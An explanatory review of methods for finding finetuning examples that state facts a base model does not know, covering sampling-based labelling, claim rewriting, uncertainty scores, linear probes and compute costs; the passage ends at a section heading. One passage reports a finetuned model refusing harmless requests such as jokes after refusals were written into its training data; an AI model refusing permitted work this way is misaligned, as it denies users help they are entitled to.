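# Screening finetuning data with probes of what a language model already knows

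## What is an unknown training example, and why might it do harm?

A large language model acquires most of its factual knowledge during pretraining, when it learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. The resulting base model can continue a passage but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Developers therefore use supervised finetuning, which trains the model further on prompts paired with the responses they want. People or other language models write these responses, usually without checking them against what the base model already knows, so some will contain facts that the base model never acquired.

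Researchers have suspected for some years that training a model on facts it doesn't already know does harm. Gao (2021), in *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, attributed the harm to imitation, because the human whom the model imitates may know more than the model does. Suppose a historian writes down the birthplace of an obscure painter, and a model that doesn't know the birthplace is trained to reproduce the sentence. The model may learn to confidently name some birthplace whenever a question asks for one. The result would be more factual hallucination, which means fluent statements that contradict the facts.

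An unknown example is a training example whose target answer the base model never produces, even when questioned repeatedly. Screening a finetuning dataset means finding these examples before training, in order to delete them or change their answers. Repeated questioning finds them but requires generating many answers per example. Reading the model's internal state as it processes each example once would use less compute.

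### Hidden states, probes and AUROC

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes one vector for each token position, a list of numbers that often runs into the thousands. That vector is the hidden state, or activation. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write the work of layer ℓ as a sum:

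h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attention(h(ℓ−1)) + MLP(h′(ℓ))

Here h′(ℓ) is the hidden state after the attention step. Attention mainly moves information between token positions. The MLP, a small network that works on each position separately, often retrieves facts. Each layer adds its output to its input, so information that an early layer adds about a name can persist through many later layers, where we can look for it.

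A forward pass runs a text once through all the model's layers. It produces every hidden state and a probability for each possible next token before the model generates an answer. Generation takes a further pass for each new token. A single answer is also weak evidence of what the model can recall, since a different prompt or random draw may give a different answer, so a careful test collects many. Reading activations could save computation by avoiding the need to generate these answers.

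The usual instrument for reading them is a probe. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, describes the method as training a classifier to predict some property from a model's internal representations. The linear version goes back to Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, who wanted to know what each layer of a network contributes. A linear probe has one weight for each dimension of the hidden state. It multiplies each number in the hidden state by its weight, adds the products and a constant, and treats the total as a score:

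score = w · h + b

To fit a probe, a researcher takes examples with known labels, runs each through the model once, saves the hidden state at a chosen layer and token, and adjusts w and b until the scores separate the labels. The language model's own weights don't change. A probe for unknown examples needs a sample that someone has labelled by questioning the model, and researchers hope that a small sample will be enough for a large dataset.

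Barez and colleagues urge caution in drawing conclusions from the mere presence of information in a network. A probe can detect a property that the model doesn't use when it answers. This matters less for a data filter than for a theory of how the model works, because the filter only has to predict the label. But it can still cause errors. A probe might respond to something that usually accompanies knowledge, such as how famous a name is, and then misclassify obscure facts about famous people.

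Most studies report a probe's accuracy as AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen Unknown example a higher score than a randomly chosen Known one. Guessing yields 0.5 and a perfect ranking yields 1. AUROC measures only ranking, so anyone who wants to delete data must still choose a cut-off. How many useful examples are deleted along with the bad ones depends on that choice and on how common Unknown examples are in the dataset.

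### Sorting facts by what the model can answer

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) gave "Unknown" its working definition and ran the first controlled test of whether unknown examples do harm. By their definition, a model knows that the answer to a question q is a if it generates a when prompted with q. A base model may not treat a question as something to answer, so the researchers put four solved questions of the same pattern before each new one. The choice of those four affects the model's answer, so they used ten different sets.

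For each question, they used each of the ten prompts to collect one greedy answer, in which the model always takes its most probable next token (temperature 0), and 16 randomly sampled answers at temperature 0.5. From these they estimated P_Correct(q, a; M, T), the probability that model M gives the correct answer a to question q at temperature T under a randomly chosen prompt. At temperature 0, the estimate is the fraction of the ten greedy answers that are correct. Above 0, it is the fraction of the 160 sampled answers that are correct.

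Two such fractions per question are enough to sort a dataset into four categories. This scheme is called SliCK, for Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge. The examples below come from the study.

| Category | Condition | Question and correct answer | The model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Every greedy answer is correct | Who founded Science of Mind? Ernest Holmes | Greedy: Ernest Holmes each time |
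| MaybeKnown | Some greedy answers are correct, but not all | What is the capital of Toledo District? Punta Gorda | Greedy: Belmopan with one prompt, Punta Gorda with another |
| WeaklyKnown | No greedy answer is correct, at least one sampled answer is | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? Journalist | Greedy: film director, actor. Sampled: musician, journalist |
| Unknown | No answer of either type is correct | Where is Benedict located? Hubbard County | Greedy: Louisiana, New Mexico. Sampled: Washington, Texas |

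The label depends on both the example and the model. A question that is Unknown for one model may well be HighlyKnown for a larger one, so a dataset has no fixed set of unknown examples.

An example can be Unknown even if the model is familiar with the name in the question. Gekhman and colleagues make this point when they explain why they did not use invented facts. A model may have learned that Barack Obama is a person without having learned where he was born, and they expect most new facts to concern subjects already familiar to the model. If they are right, a detector that reacts only to unfamiliar names would miss a large share of Unknown examples.

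The researchers labeled questions by comparing the model's answers with the target by exact match, which can reject a correct answer that is worded differently. They read 100 rejected answers and found that 90 were wrong, 6 were paraphrases, and 4 were more or less specific than the target. Performance after finetuning provides a second check on the labels, and the finetuned models in the per-category comparison answered at most 3.2% of the Unknown test questions correctly. The researchers also tried a shortcut that Kadavath and colleagues had devised in 2022, which shows the model the question with the correct answer, asks whether the answer is true, and uses the probability of "True" as a score. When both methods marked the same fraction of questions as Unknown, finetuned models answered many more of the shortcut's Unknown questions correctly, which means that the shortcut had mislabeled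 more known questions. Using fewer than ten prompts in SliCK also let more known questions into the Unknown category. The researchers described the comparison as preliminary, but it suggests that SliCK's repeated prompting is worth at least some of the extra computation.

### What unknown examples did to PaLM 2

Gekhman and colleagues took their questions from EntityQuestions, a dataset of short questions and answers made from Wikidata facts. Each fact links a subject to an object by a relation. For example, the fact that Paris is located in France becomes the question "Where is Paris located?" with the answer "France". The model was PaLM 2-S, the middle one of five sizes of a Google base model. SliCK classified 24% of the dataset as HighlyKnown, 23% as MaybeKnown, 17% as WeaklyKnown and 36% as Unknown, meaning that the model never produced the correct answer in 170 attempts at the question.

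The researchers built training sets of 6,142 examples from 12 relations. They varied only the share of Unknown examples, from none to all, and kept the mix of relations constant. Every run updated all the model's parameters and lasted 50 epochs, or passes through the training set. The researchers compared two stopping points. Early stopping uses the model from the epoch with the best accuracy on separate development questions, which came after 5 to 10 epochs. Convergence is the end of the 50 epochs, when the model reproduces every training answer.

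The researchers measured hallucination by accuracy on test questions. No subject or object appeared in both the training and the test questions, so training could not supply the test answers, and a finetuned model would still fail the questions that the base model could not answer. A difference in accuracy between two finetuned models must then come mostly from questions that the base model could answer, and the researchers count a wrong answer to one of those as a hallucination. They do not distinguish a fact that training has erased from a fact that is still in the weights but that the model no longer produces. About a third of the test questions (3,462 of 10,481) were Unknown, so even a model that used all its prior knowledge would score only around 67%.

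A higher share of Unknown examples lowered accuracy at every training length, and longer training made the drop larger, up to 14 points. Because the datasets were all the same size, the drop could also have come from having fewer Known examples. The researchers therefore deleted the Unknown examples from each training set and retrained on the rest. At early stopping, the deletion made almost no difference to accuracy. At convergence, models trained on the full dataset did worse than models trained on only its Known examples, and the gap grew with the share of Unknown examples. Models trained only on Known examples lost very little accuracy between early stopping and convergence.

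How fast the model fits each type of example explains the timing. By the early stopping point, it had fitted most of the Known examples, meaning that it gave the target answer to the training question, but only a small fraction of the Unknown ones. Fitting the rest took many more epochs, and development accuracy fell during that time. Unknown examples therefore do little harm until the model fits them.

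A linear regression puts numbers on this. After every epoch of every run, the researchers recorded test accuracy and the number of training examples of each type that the model had fitted by then. The best fit was

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (fitted Known ÷ dataset size) − 8.3 × (fitted Unknown ÷ dataset size)

with accuracy in percent. The inputs are shares of the whole dataset that the model has *fitted*, so an Unknown example that it has not yet learned counts for nothing. Take a dataset that is half Known and half Unknown. With all the Known examples fitted and none of the Unknown, the formula gives about 40.6%; once the model has fitted the Unknown half too, it gives about 36.4%. The measured accuracies for such a dataset were 43.0% at early stopping and 38.8% at convergence. The formula thus comes out some two points low in both cases and gets the size of the fall about right.

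The regression explains 86% of the variation in accuracy. Its two slopes are similar in size, so learning one Unknown example roughly cancels the gain from learning one Known example. The regression shows only a correlation across epochs; the evidence that Unknown examples cause the loss comes from the deletion experiment. The pattern also held for seven relations that were absent from training, though the slopes were smaller (+3.2 and −3.0) and accuracy fell by at most 6 points instead of 14. For example, learning unknown locations made the model worse at naming founders. Gekhman and colleagues take this as a sign that the model learns a general behaviour of answering without a basis in what it knows.

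Even if early stopping avoids most of the harm, there may still be a reason to screen the data. Finetuning in practice often mixes many tasks, each with its own best stopping point, so a developer who stops early enough for the trivia may stop too early for another task. The researchers suggest filtering as an alternative, based on what they call initial evidence.

### The best examples are the half-known ones

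So far, "Known" has meant every category except Unknown. Gekhman and colleagues also trained on each category alone, always with 6,142 examples, and on a set with the natural mix of all four. The table gives accuracy in percent, first at early stopping and then at convergence.

| Training examples | All test questions | HighlyKnown test questions | MaybeKnown test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown only | 40.5 → 40.0 | 98.7 → 98.4 | 60.1 → 58.8 |
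| MaybeKnown only | 43.6 → 43.2 | 98.4 → 97.5 | 69.9 → 68.2 |
| WeaklyKnown only | 39.2 → 35.4 | 95.0 → 73.5 | 59.2 → 55.8 |
| Unknown only | 37.5 → 25.8 | 95.6 → 55.8 | 52.9 → 36.6 |
| Natural mix | 43.5 → 41.8 | 98.0 → 95.5 | 67.6 → 61.7 |

The Unknown row shows the harm most clearly. After training to convergence on only Unknown facts, the model got almost half of the HighlyKnown questions wrong, which the base model had answered correctly under all ten prompts.

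More surprisingly, the facts a model knows best do not make the best training data. At early stopping, training on MaybeKnown examples beat training on HighlyKnown ones by 3.1 points, mostly because accuracy on MaybeKnown test questions rose from 60.1% to 69.9%. These questions make up about a quarter of the test set, so they account for roughly 2.5 of the 3.1 points. Accuracy on HighlyKnown questions hardly changed. Gekhman and colleagues conclude that a model needs MaybeKnown examples in training to handle such questions well later. Plausibly, this is because the model already recalls HighlyKnown facts under any prompt, whereas training on MaybeKnown examples teaches it to reliably recall facts that it previously recalled only some of the time.

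Keeping only the examples with the highest knowledge scores can be worse than not filtering at all. In this experiment, the top category alone gave 40.5% at early stopping, three points below the unfiltered natural mix, and it was still behind at convergence. The useful cutoff is lower, somewhere around the WeaklyKnown examples, which also did harm with long training even though they were counted as Known in the main experiment. A screening probe therefore has to be accurate in the middle of the range, where the model answers correctly only some of the time. Separating facts it always gets right from facts it never does is presumably easier.

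### Changing the answer instead of deleting the example

Deleting Unknown examples discards questions that might be useful for training the model to admit ignorance. In the dataset with equal halves of Known and Unknown examples, Gekhman and colleagues instead replaced every Unknown target with "I don't know" and trained as before. With the original targets, the model answered every test question, and its accuracy fell from 43.0% at early stopping to 38.8% at convergence. With the new targets, its accuracy on the questions it answered was 61.8% at both points, while the share of questions it answered fell from 58.7% to 55.6%.

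The 61.8% figure leaves out the questions that the model declined, so it is not directly comparable with the 43.0%. Over all test questions at early stopping, the relabelled model answered about 36% correctly and about 22% wrongly, against 43% and 57% for the ordinary one. It lost some right answers but avoided well over half of the wrong ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. The researchers thought relabelling might be the most promising approach of those they tried. Like deletion, it requires first finding out which examples are Unknown.

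### How far the result reaches, and what might explain it

The 2024 experiments used full finetuning on a single model, with short factual questions and no other tasks mixed in. Later work has reduced the doubt about whether the effect depends on the choice of model. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) reproduced it on open models from the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 families in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, and Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) reproduced it on Qwen 3 with real instruction data in *Stick to What You Know*.

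The cause is less settled. Gao argues that imitation teaches a model to answer beyond its knowledge, which is consistent with errors spreading to unrelated questions. Kaplan and colleagues disagree and attribute the errors to interference between new facts and stored facts about similar names. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied the role of attention in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*. They invented biographies with four attributes (birth year, death year, major and university), taught some of them to Qwen2.5-1.5B by further pretraining, and held others back as unknown. Then they finetuned the model on questions about both. As errors increased, the model attended less to the person's name when it began to answer. Adding a few known facts late in training restored this attention and removed much of the hallucination, so the link is more than a coincidence,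 but this does not rule out the other explanations.

Dang and colleagues' most practical finding is that the damage depends on how the unknown facts are spread. When they replaced part of one attribute's facts with unknown ones and kept the rest, accuracy declined slowly at first and then sharply as unknown facts came to dominate. When they removed the remaining known facts, so that the model saw only unknown facts about that attribute, accuracy dropped severely even at low replacement rates (the lowest they tested was 5%). They saw the same pattern with real questions from EntityQuestions. The overall share of Unknown examples, which Gekhman and colleagues varied, therefore doesn't fully predict the damage. A filter could remove most of the unknown examples in a dataset and still leave much of the harm if those it missed were all of one type and no known examples of that type remained.

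## How are unknown examples found today, and what does that cost?

The most direct way to find unknown examples is to question the model. SliCK, Gekhman and colleagues' sampling procedure, samples 170 answers per example, 17 for each of ten prompts. This works well for trivia questions, where the target answer is a single name or date. But in chat finetuning data, a typical target is a paragraph with a dozen or more facts. The model may know all but one of them, so a single label for the whole example is too coarse.

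### Questioning the model claim by claim

Becker and colleagues extended questioning to such data with a procedure they call Recall Rewrite. A stronger model, gpt-5-mini, splits each target response into claims that can be checked separately. It sets aside claims that need no stored knowledge, such as opinions and inferences from the prompt. For each remaining claim, it writes five differently worded questions, and the base model answers each question twice. The stronger model then judges whether each answer entails, contradicts or is unrelated to the claim.

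A claim counts as known if the answers to at least two of the five questions entail it and the answers to at most two contradict it. Becker and colleagues require two entailing answers because the wording of a single question can give the answer away. They allow two contradictions because a vague question may have several right answers. Finally, the stronger model rewrites the response without the unknown claims, or replaces it with a refusal if too little remains.

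Recall Rewrite was applied to 3,468 examples from OASST1, a crowd-sourced collection of conversations with an assistant, using Qwen 3 4B as the base model. It classified 20.6% of the 39,853 claims that needed stored knowledge as unknown. One was that dark matter makes up about 85% of the matter in the universe. The claim is true, but all ten of the model's answers gave 27%, which is dark matter's share of mass and energy together. Recall Rewrite removed the claim because the model could not recall it, regardless of whether it was true.

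Even this much questioning leaves errors in the labels. When asked about Warsaw becoming the capital of Poland-Lithuania, Qwen gave the correct year, 1596, in nine of ten answers. But the questions also asked for the city, and three answers named the wrong one, which was enough to remove the claim. About a fifth of the removed claims (1,575 of 8,199) never received a contradicting answer. A probe trained on these labels would also learn from the wrong ones.

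### Training on the model's own answers

Another approach avoids the search for unknown facts. Lin, Gao and colleagues (*FLAME*, 2024) found that more factual training data did not necessarily produce a more factual model. The more factual data came from a system that looks up documents before it answers, and they suspected that the documents contained facts the model didn't know. They therefore have the base model write the targets for prompts that call for facts, and keep the original targets for other prompts, such as requests to summarise a text.

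This needs only one generated answer per factual prompt, but it assumes that a model knows whatever it writes. A base model also makes things up, and training on those fabrications could make it fabricate more. Replacing the whole target also discards facts that the model knows but didn't mention. Becker and colleagues therefore tested a variant, Evidence Rewrite, which checks the model's answer against Wikipedia and keeps only the claims that the evidence supports.

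### Using the probability of the target

A forward pass over a training example already yields a measure of how expected its answer was. The target loss of an answer a to a question q is

L(a | q) = −Σ log p(aₜ | q, a₁ … aₜ₋₁)

where the sum runs over the tokens of the answer. A high loss means that the model found the answer improbable. Anyone who runs the model to collect hidden states for a probe gets this number at no extra cost, so a probe has to beat it to be worth training.

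The target loss L gives the probability, exp(−L), that the model would write exactly the target answer when sampling at temperature 1. SliCK estimates a similar probability, at a lower temperature and over ten prompts, by generating answers and counting the matches. The forward pass that computes the loss also shows whether each target token was the model's most likely token, and therefore whether its greedy answer would have matched. If only one wording counts as correct, scoring the target under SliCK's ten prompts would recover most of the information in its 170 generated answers.

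A single loss value is a cruder measure. It rises when the model knows the fact but would have worded it differently, or when a base model given a bare question assigns a low probability to an answer coming next. It can also be low when the model doesn't know the fact. A model trained on no text about Scott McGrew may still assign "journalist" a fairly high probability, because journalism is a common occupation. In a long response, an unknown date contributes only a few tokens, so it barely changes a loss averaged over hundreds of predictable words.

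Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Truthfulness and Informativeness with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning*, deal with wording and length by scoring each claim separately. Their method, UNIT, uses a measure called claim-conditioned probability. At each token of a claim, it takes the model's most probable alternatives and passes them to a second model that judges whether one statement entails or contradicts another. Alternatives that would change the subject drop out, which leaves the ratio

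probability of tokens with the same meaning ÷ probability of tokens with the same or a contradicting meaning

For example, in the claim that Paris has a population of 2 million, a model might give probability 0.3 to "2", 0.1 to "two", 0.4 to "3", and the remaining 0.2 to words that would turn the sentence into a different kind of statement. The ratio is the combined probability of "2" and "two", which mean the same thing, divided by the combined probability of all three number words, or 0.4 ÷ 0.8 = 0.5. The claim's uncertainty is 1 minus the product of the ratios for all its tokens.

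UNIT marks the most uncertain quarter of all claims in the dataset as unfamiliar, and a language model rewrites each response without them. Wu and colleagues chose this cut-off for simplicity, but because it is relative, UNIT removes a quarter of the claims even from a dataset that the model knows perfectly. Wu and colleagues also tested a version that leaves each response intact and appends a list of its uncertain claims, so that the finetuned model learns to flag claims it is uncertain about.

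They finetuned two models on LFRQA, a set of long human-written answers in seven domains, then fact-checked biographies the models wrote. With the whole dataset, cutting unfamiliar claims raised the share of true claims from 50.2% to 70.5% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 49.6% to 54.4% for Qwen 2.5 14B. Truthfulness rose in every combination of model, data mix and test they tried. As rated by GPT-4o, Llama's answers became less informative each time, while Qwen's became more informative more often than they became less so. All these runs lasted only three epochs. Gekhman and colleagues had found unknown examples nearly harmless with early stopping, so the gains suggest that early stopping protects less when responses are long. But the cuts also shortened the training responses, so some of the gain may come from models learning to make fewer claims.

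Because the measure depends on context, it can miss an error that follows from an earlier one. Suppose a worked solution wrongly states that a = 2 + 2 = 3 and then that b = a + 1 = 4. The model assigns a low probability to the first step but a high probability to the second, which follows from the first. Wu and colleagues therefore apply the measure only to prompts that ask for information.

### The methods compared on the same data

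Becker and colleagues trained Qwen 3 4B on five versions of OASST1 with identical settings. They tested each model on two sets of 500 prompts. The WildHalu prompts cover varied real-world subjects, about half of which have no Wikipedia page, and the Bios prompts are for biographies of people who have a Wikipedia page. An automatic pipeline split the answers into claims and checked each claim against retrieved evidence. Each cell in the table gives the WildHalu number first, then the Bios number.

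| Training targets | Refusals | Supported claims | Share of claims supported | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original responses | 2 / 4 | 8,059 / 5,061 | 76.6% / 36.0% | 74.4 / 34.1 |
| FLAME | 6 / 6 | 7,882 / 5,066 | 73.0% / 34.0% | 74.4 / 33.4 |
| Evidence Rewrite | 1 / 6 | 7,842 / 3,663 | 80.1% / 42.3% | 78.3 / 39.9 |
| UNIT | 0 / 3 | 8,111 / 5,043 | 81.2% / 45.1% | 79.4 / 43.1 |
| Recall Rewrite | 55 / 252 | 6,157 / 2,561 | 84.2% / 56.2% | 84.1 / 76.4 |

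FLAME brought no improvement, though this test covers only its supervised stage, not the preference training that Lin and colleagues add afterwards. Recall Rewrite has the best scores, but its model declined to write half of the biographies. FActScore is the average share of supported claims per response, and Becker and colleagues count a refusal as fully supported, so a model that refused every prompt would score 100.

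The refusals were mostly justified. The ordinary model, trained on the original responses, answered 248 of the 252 biography prompts that the Recall Rewrite model declined, and in 224 of those answers fewer than 40% of the claims were true. For example, it described the Danish archer Maja Jager as a Swedish singer. The refusals on WildHalu were less accurate. Eight of the 55 were about subjects that the ordinary model had described mostly correctly, including a blood-thinning drug about which it made 21 true claims and no false ones.

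Declining the hardest prompts also raises the share of supported claims among the remaining answers. A fairer comparison uses only the 248 people whom both models described. For these people, the ordinary model averaged 14.7 true claims and 15.6 false claims per biography, while the Recall Rewrite model averaged 10.3 true claims and 8.0 false claims. The share of true claims rose from about 49% to 56%, a much smaller increase than the one from 36.0% to 56.2% in the table.

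UNIT kept almost exactly as many true claims about the 500 people as ordinary training did, and produced roughly a third fewer false ones, down from about 9,000 to 6,100. In another run of Recall Rewrite, Becker and colleagues kept the same filter but cut the refusals in the training data from 302 to 100. The model then declined 66 biographies, and 43.9% of its claims were supported, slightly below UNIT's 45.1%. Much of Recall Rewrite's lead on biographies therefore seems to come from teaching the model to refuse rather than from finding unknown claims more accurately.

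Recall Rewrite also improved a second base model, OLMo 3 7B, raising the supported share from 77.9% to 82.7% on WildHalu and from 37.3% to 47.3% on Bios, where the model declined to write 120 biographies. Qwen's general abilities suffered little, with its average over four benchmarks of coding, mathematics, instruction following and common misconceptions falling from 69.8 to 68.9. But it also refused 30 of 541 instruction-following prompts, mostly requests for things like jokes and poems. The rewriting model had put refusals of such requests into the training data, including a refusal to tell a funny joke.

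### Changing only the share of known claims

The comparison above changes several things at once, including the length of the responses and the number of refusals. So Becker and colleagues built three more datasets from the same prompts, each with 1,777 ordinary responses and 302 refusals. Of the claims that needed stored knowledge, one dataset kept only known ones, another kept equal numbers of known and unknown ones, and the third kept only unknown ones. As before, the first number is for WildHalu and the second for Bios.

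| Known claims in the training data | Refusals | Supported claims | Share of claims supported | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 97 / 214 | 5,418 / 2,679 | 84.7% / 51.8% | 86.1 / 69.9 |
| 50% | 45 / 13 | 5,806 / 4,268 | 78.7% / 39.5% | 80.4 / 38.7 |
| 0% | 22 / 4 | 4,458 / 3,680 | 79.0% / 39.1% | 79.5 / 38.4 |

All three datasets contained the same number of refusals, but the models declined to write 214, 13 and 4 biographies. Refusal examples apparently have little effect when the other responses state facts the model doesn't know. This is the best evidence that unknown claims in ordinary instruction data cause hallucination. However, it comes from a single base model, and the responses with only unknown claims were also shorter (12.6 claims on average, against 16.5).

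The model was about as unreliable with half the claims unknown as with all of them unknown, so almost all the improvement came as the share of known claims rose from 50% to 100%. The experiment didn't test any shares within that range, which includes the original OASST1 responses at 79%, so it doesn't show how many unknown claims a filter can miss before the benefit disappears. A filter that takes little compute but misses many unknown claims could achieve very little.

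Becker and colleagues describe Recall Rewrite as more useful for diagnosis than as a complete method for preparing data at scale. They conclude that large finetuning pipelines will need approximations of its questioning that take less compute. They don't test an approximation based on hidden states.

### Predicting knowledge without running the model

*Efficient Knowledge Probing of Large Language Models by Adapting Pre-trained Embeddings* (Sharma, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents PEEK, a method that uses even less compute because it doesn't run the language model on most examples. PEEK questions the model about a sample of facts, then predicts whether it knows other facts from their text. A separate embedding model turns each fact into a vector, placing sentences of similar meaning close together. A linear layer on that vector learns to predict whether the language model knows the fact.

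In the main experiment, Sharma and colleagues drew true statements from two large databases, DBpedia and YAGO, and asked the language model whether each was true or false. For Llama 3.1 8B, the best of six text embedding models reached an AUROC of 0.81 on DBpedia and 0.69 on YAGO, while a classifier on Llama's own hidden states reached 0.61 and 0.59. For GPT-4o-mini, the best embeddings reached 0.86 and 0.83.

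These figures are weak evidence about Unknown examples, although they do count against the view that hidden states are the better source. The label records whether a model *recognises* a true statement, which is easier than producing the missing fact. Choosing the best of six embedding models after seeing the results also makes the method look better than it is, since the worst scored 0.51 on DBpedia, barely better than guessing. PEEK also failed for Llama 3.3 70B, because that model's true-or-false answers were close to random and had no pattern to predict.

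PEEK is still a useful control. An embedding of the text contains no information about what a particular model has learned, so it can only pick up what makes facts easy or hard for language models in general, such as the fame of the people involved. If a probe on hidden states does no better, it may be measuring the same thing. PEEK may save little compute on a small model, because the two strongest embedding models are adapted from language models and running one may take about as much compute as a forward pass through the small model. The method makes more sense for very large models, or for commercial ones whose hidden states are not available.

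### What the questioning costs

The cost of SliCK depends on how long the prompts and answers are. Assume that a prompt with four solved questions and the new one takes 150 tokens, and that an answer takes five. Assume also that the model processes each prompt once and caches the result for all 17 answers. SliCK then processes

10 × 150 + 170 × 5 = 2,350 tokens per example

Without the cache, each prompt would be processed 17 times, for a total of 26,350 tokens. A single forward pass over the question and its target processes about 30 tokens.

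If SliCK labels 5,000 examples to train a probe, and the probe then screens the whole dataset of N examples, the two routes cost

SliCK alone: 2,350 × N
Probe: 2,350 × 5,000 + 30 × N

| Examples in the dataset | SliCK alone | Probe with 5,000 labels | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 11.75 million tokens | 11.9 million | none |
| 10,000 | 23.5 million | 12.05 million | about 2-fold |
| 100,000 | 235 million | 14.75 million | 16-fold |
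| 1,000,000 | 2.35 billion | 41.75 million | 56-fold |

Using a probe costs the same as questioning the model about every example when the dataset has about 5,065 examples, just above the number of labels used to train the probe. For a dataset the size of OASST1, a developer would do better to question the model about every example, unless a probe can learn from far fewer labels.

For short questions, finding the unknown examples with SliCK can take several times more computation than the finetuning itself. Training on a token takes roughly three times the computation of a forward pass, so one epoch on a 30-token example takes about as much as a forward pass over 90 tokens. SliCK processes 2,350 tokens per example, which is equivalent to about 26 epochs of training.

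Comparing probes with SliCK favors the probes, however, because trivia can be screened with less compute than SliCK uses. A developer could score the target answer under the ten prompts instead of sampling answers. If all questions of one pattern share the same solved questions, the cache can hold those too, and each example then takes about 10 × 30 = 300 tokens. A probe could reduce that by at most a factor of ten, and the scoring would still average over ten prompts, which a single forward pass can't do.

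Scoring is harder to substitute for questioning when a claim can be worded in many ways, and these cases are the most expensive. Recall Rewrite had the base model generate nearly 400,000 answers for OASST1, about 115 per example. The stronger model processed another 194.5 million tokens for $43.98. At that rate, a million examples would cost about $12,700 in fees, plus the base model's own computation. Writing the questions and judging the answers accounted for 88% of the fees, and a probe that could assess each claim would make both steps unnecessary. Splitting the responses into claims and rewriting them would still cost about $1,600 per million examples.

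## How does a linear probe estimate what a model knows about an entity?

Much factual training data is about entities, meaning named people, places, organisations and works. A model that knows little about an entity will probably fail most questions about it, so a screen could estimate how much the model knows about each entity instead of testing it on each fact. *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token* (Gottesman and Geva, 2024) introduces a linear probe called KEEN (Knowledge Estimation of ENtities), which uses the hidden states a model computes for an entity's name to predict what share of questions about the entity the model would answer correctly. For example, Pythia 12B answered 8 of 12 questions about George Washington correctly, so the correct prediction for his name is 0.67.

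KEEN's target is graded, but it averages over different questions, whereas SliCK averages over many attempts at one question. A target of 0.5 may mean that the model always recalls half of the facts and never recalls the rest. KEEN therefore can't identify the facts a model recalls only some of the time, which Gekhman and colleagues found most useful for training.

### Why the last token of a name carries the knowledge

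KEEN builds on research into how models recall facts. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied how GPT-2 and GPT-J complete statements such as "Beats Music is owned by" with the right word, "Apple". For about 1,200 statements that each model completed correctly, they disabled parts of the computation to see which ones the correct answer depended on. In the early layers, the MLPs add information about the subject to the hidden state at the last token of its name. Information about the relation ("is owned by") moves to the end of the prompt. In the upper layers, attention at the end of the prompt extracts the matching attribute from the name's hidden state.

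The last token matters because each position in these models can draw only on itself and earlier positions. If a model splits "Napoleon" into "N", "ap" and "oleon", only the position of "oleon" has access to the whole name. To see what the last position holds, Geva and colleagues converted its hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary and looked at the 50 highest-scoring tokens. For Joe Montana, GPT-J's top 50 included "NFL", "football" and "quarterback". In the upper layers, close to half of these tokens also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, far more than at other positions. Disabling the early MLPs of GPT-2 cut that share by about 88%, while disabling attention cut it by less than 30%.

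The hidden state thus holds many attributes before the model has selected the relevant one. The correct answer is usually not prominent yet, ranking about 1,000th in the vocabulary on average at this position. The last token of a name is therefore a better place to measure how much a model knows about someone than to look for a particular fact. But Geva and colleagues studied only correct completions, so they did not show what the hidden state looks like when the model knows little. KEEN relies on the assumption that hidden states differ enough between entities the model knows well and those it knows little about for a linear probe to detect the difference.

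*Physics of Language Models* (2023) reports that a model encodes facts linearly at the entity's name only if pretraining restated them in varied ways. Without that variation, the model can still memorise the text but can hardly answer questions about it. This helps with screening, because facts that a linear probe can't read tend to be ones the model can't produce when asked. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) reports that linear representations of a relation, such as country to capital, depend strongly on how often the subject and object occur together in the pretraining data.

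### From a name to a score

KEEN inserts the name into a neutral prompt, "This document describes [name]", and runs the model once. The opening words keep the name out of the first position, where hidden states are often unusual for reasons unrelated to the text. KEEN then takes the hidden state at the last token of the name from three consecutive layers, centred three-quarters of the way through the model. In LLaMA2 7B, which has 32 layers, these are layers 23, 24 and 25.

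Some dimensions of a hidden state have a much larger range than others, so KEEN rescales each one to run from 0 to 1:

ĥ = (h − min) ÷ (max − min)

Here min and max are the lowest and highest values of that dimension, at that layer, over a set of subjects. The average of the three rescaled vectors is the probe's input, z. The probe passes the weighted sum of z's entries, θ · z, through a sigmoid, a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1:

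score = σ(θ · z), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x))

The sigmoid changes the spacing of the scores but not their order. Gottesman and Geva included it because probes without it gave almost every subject a score near 0.5.

Training finds the weights θ that minimise the squared error, (y − score)², over the training subjects, where y is the share of questions the model answered correctly. The researchers tried several learning rates and kept the version whose scores correlated best with accuracy on separate development subjects. Training took at most half an hour on a single GPU. The probe for LLaMA2 7B has 4,096 weights but only 2,223 training subjects, so it could fit its training data largely by chance. Only its performance on unseen names is therefore informative.

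To create the labels, the researchers sampled 3,472 subjects from PopQA, a collection of trivia questions, and generated an average of 5.3 questions about each from Wikidata facts. They counted an answer as correct if it matched any accepted form of the target under at least one wording of the question, a more lenient standard than SliCK's. They divided the subjects into 2,223 for training, 555 for development and 694 for testing. *LMEnt* (2025), a suite of models and data for tracing knowledge back to pretraining text, describes PopQA as dominated by questions about rare facts, so the sample should contain many of the little-known subjects that a screen looks for.

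Scoring a new entity with a fitted probe takes one forward pass over a short prompt, and the score applies to every example that names the entity. Gottesman and Geva estimate that asking the questions would take 5 to 27 times as long. Their estimate leaves out the time needed to find the names in a text. Some questions, such as how exercise influences mental health, also have no entity to score.

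### Accuracy on unseen names

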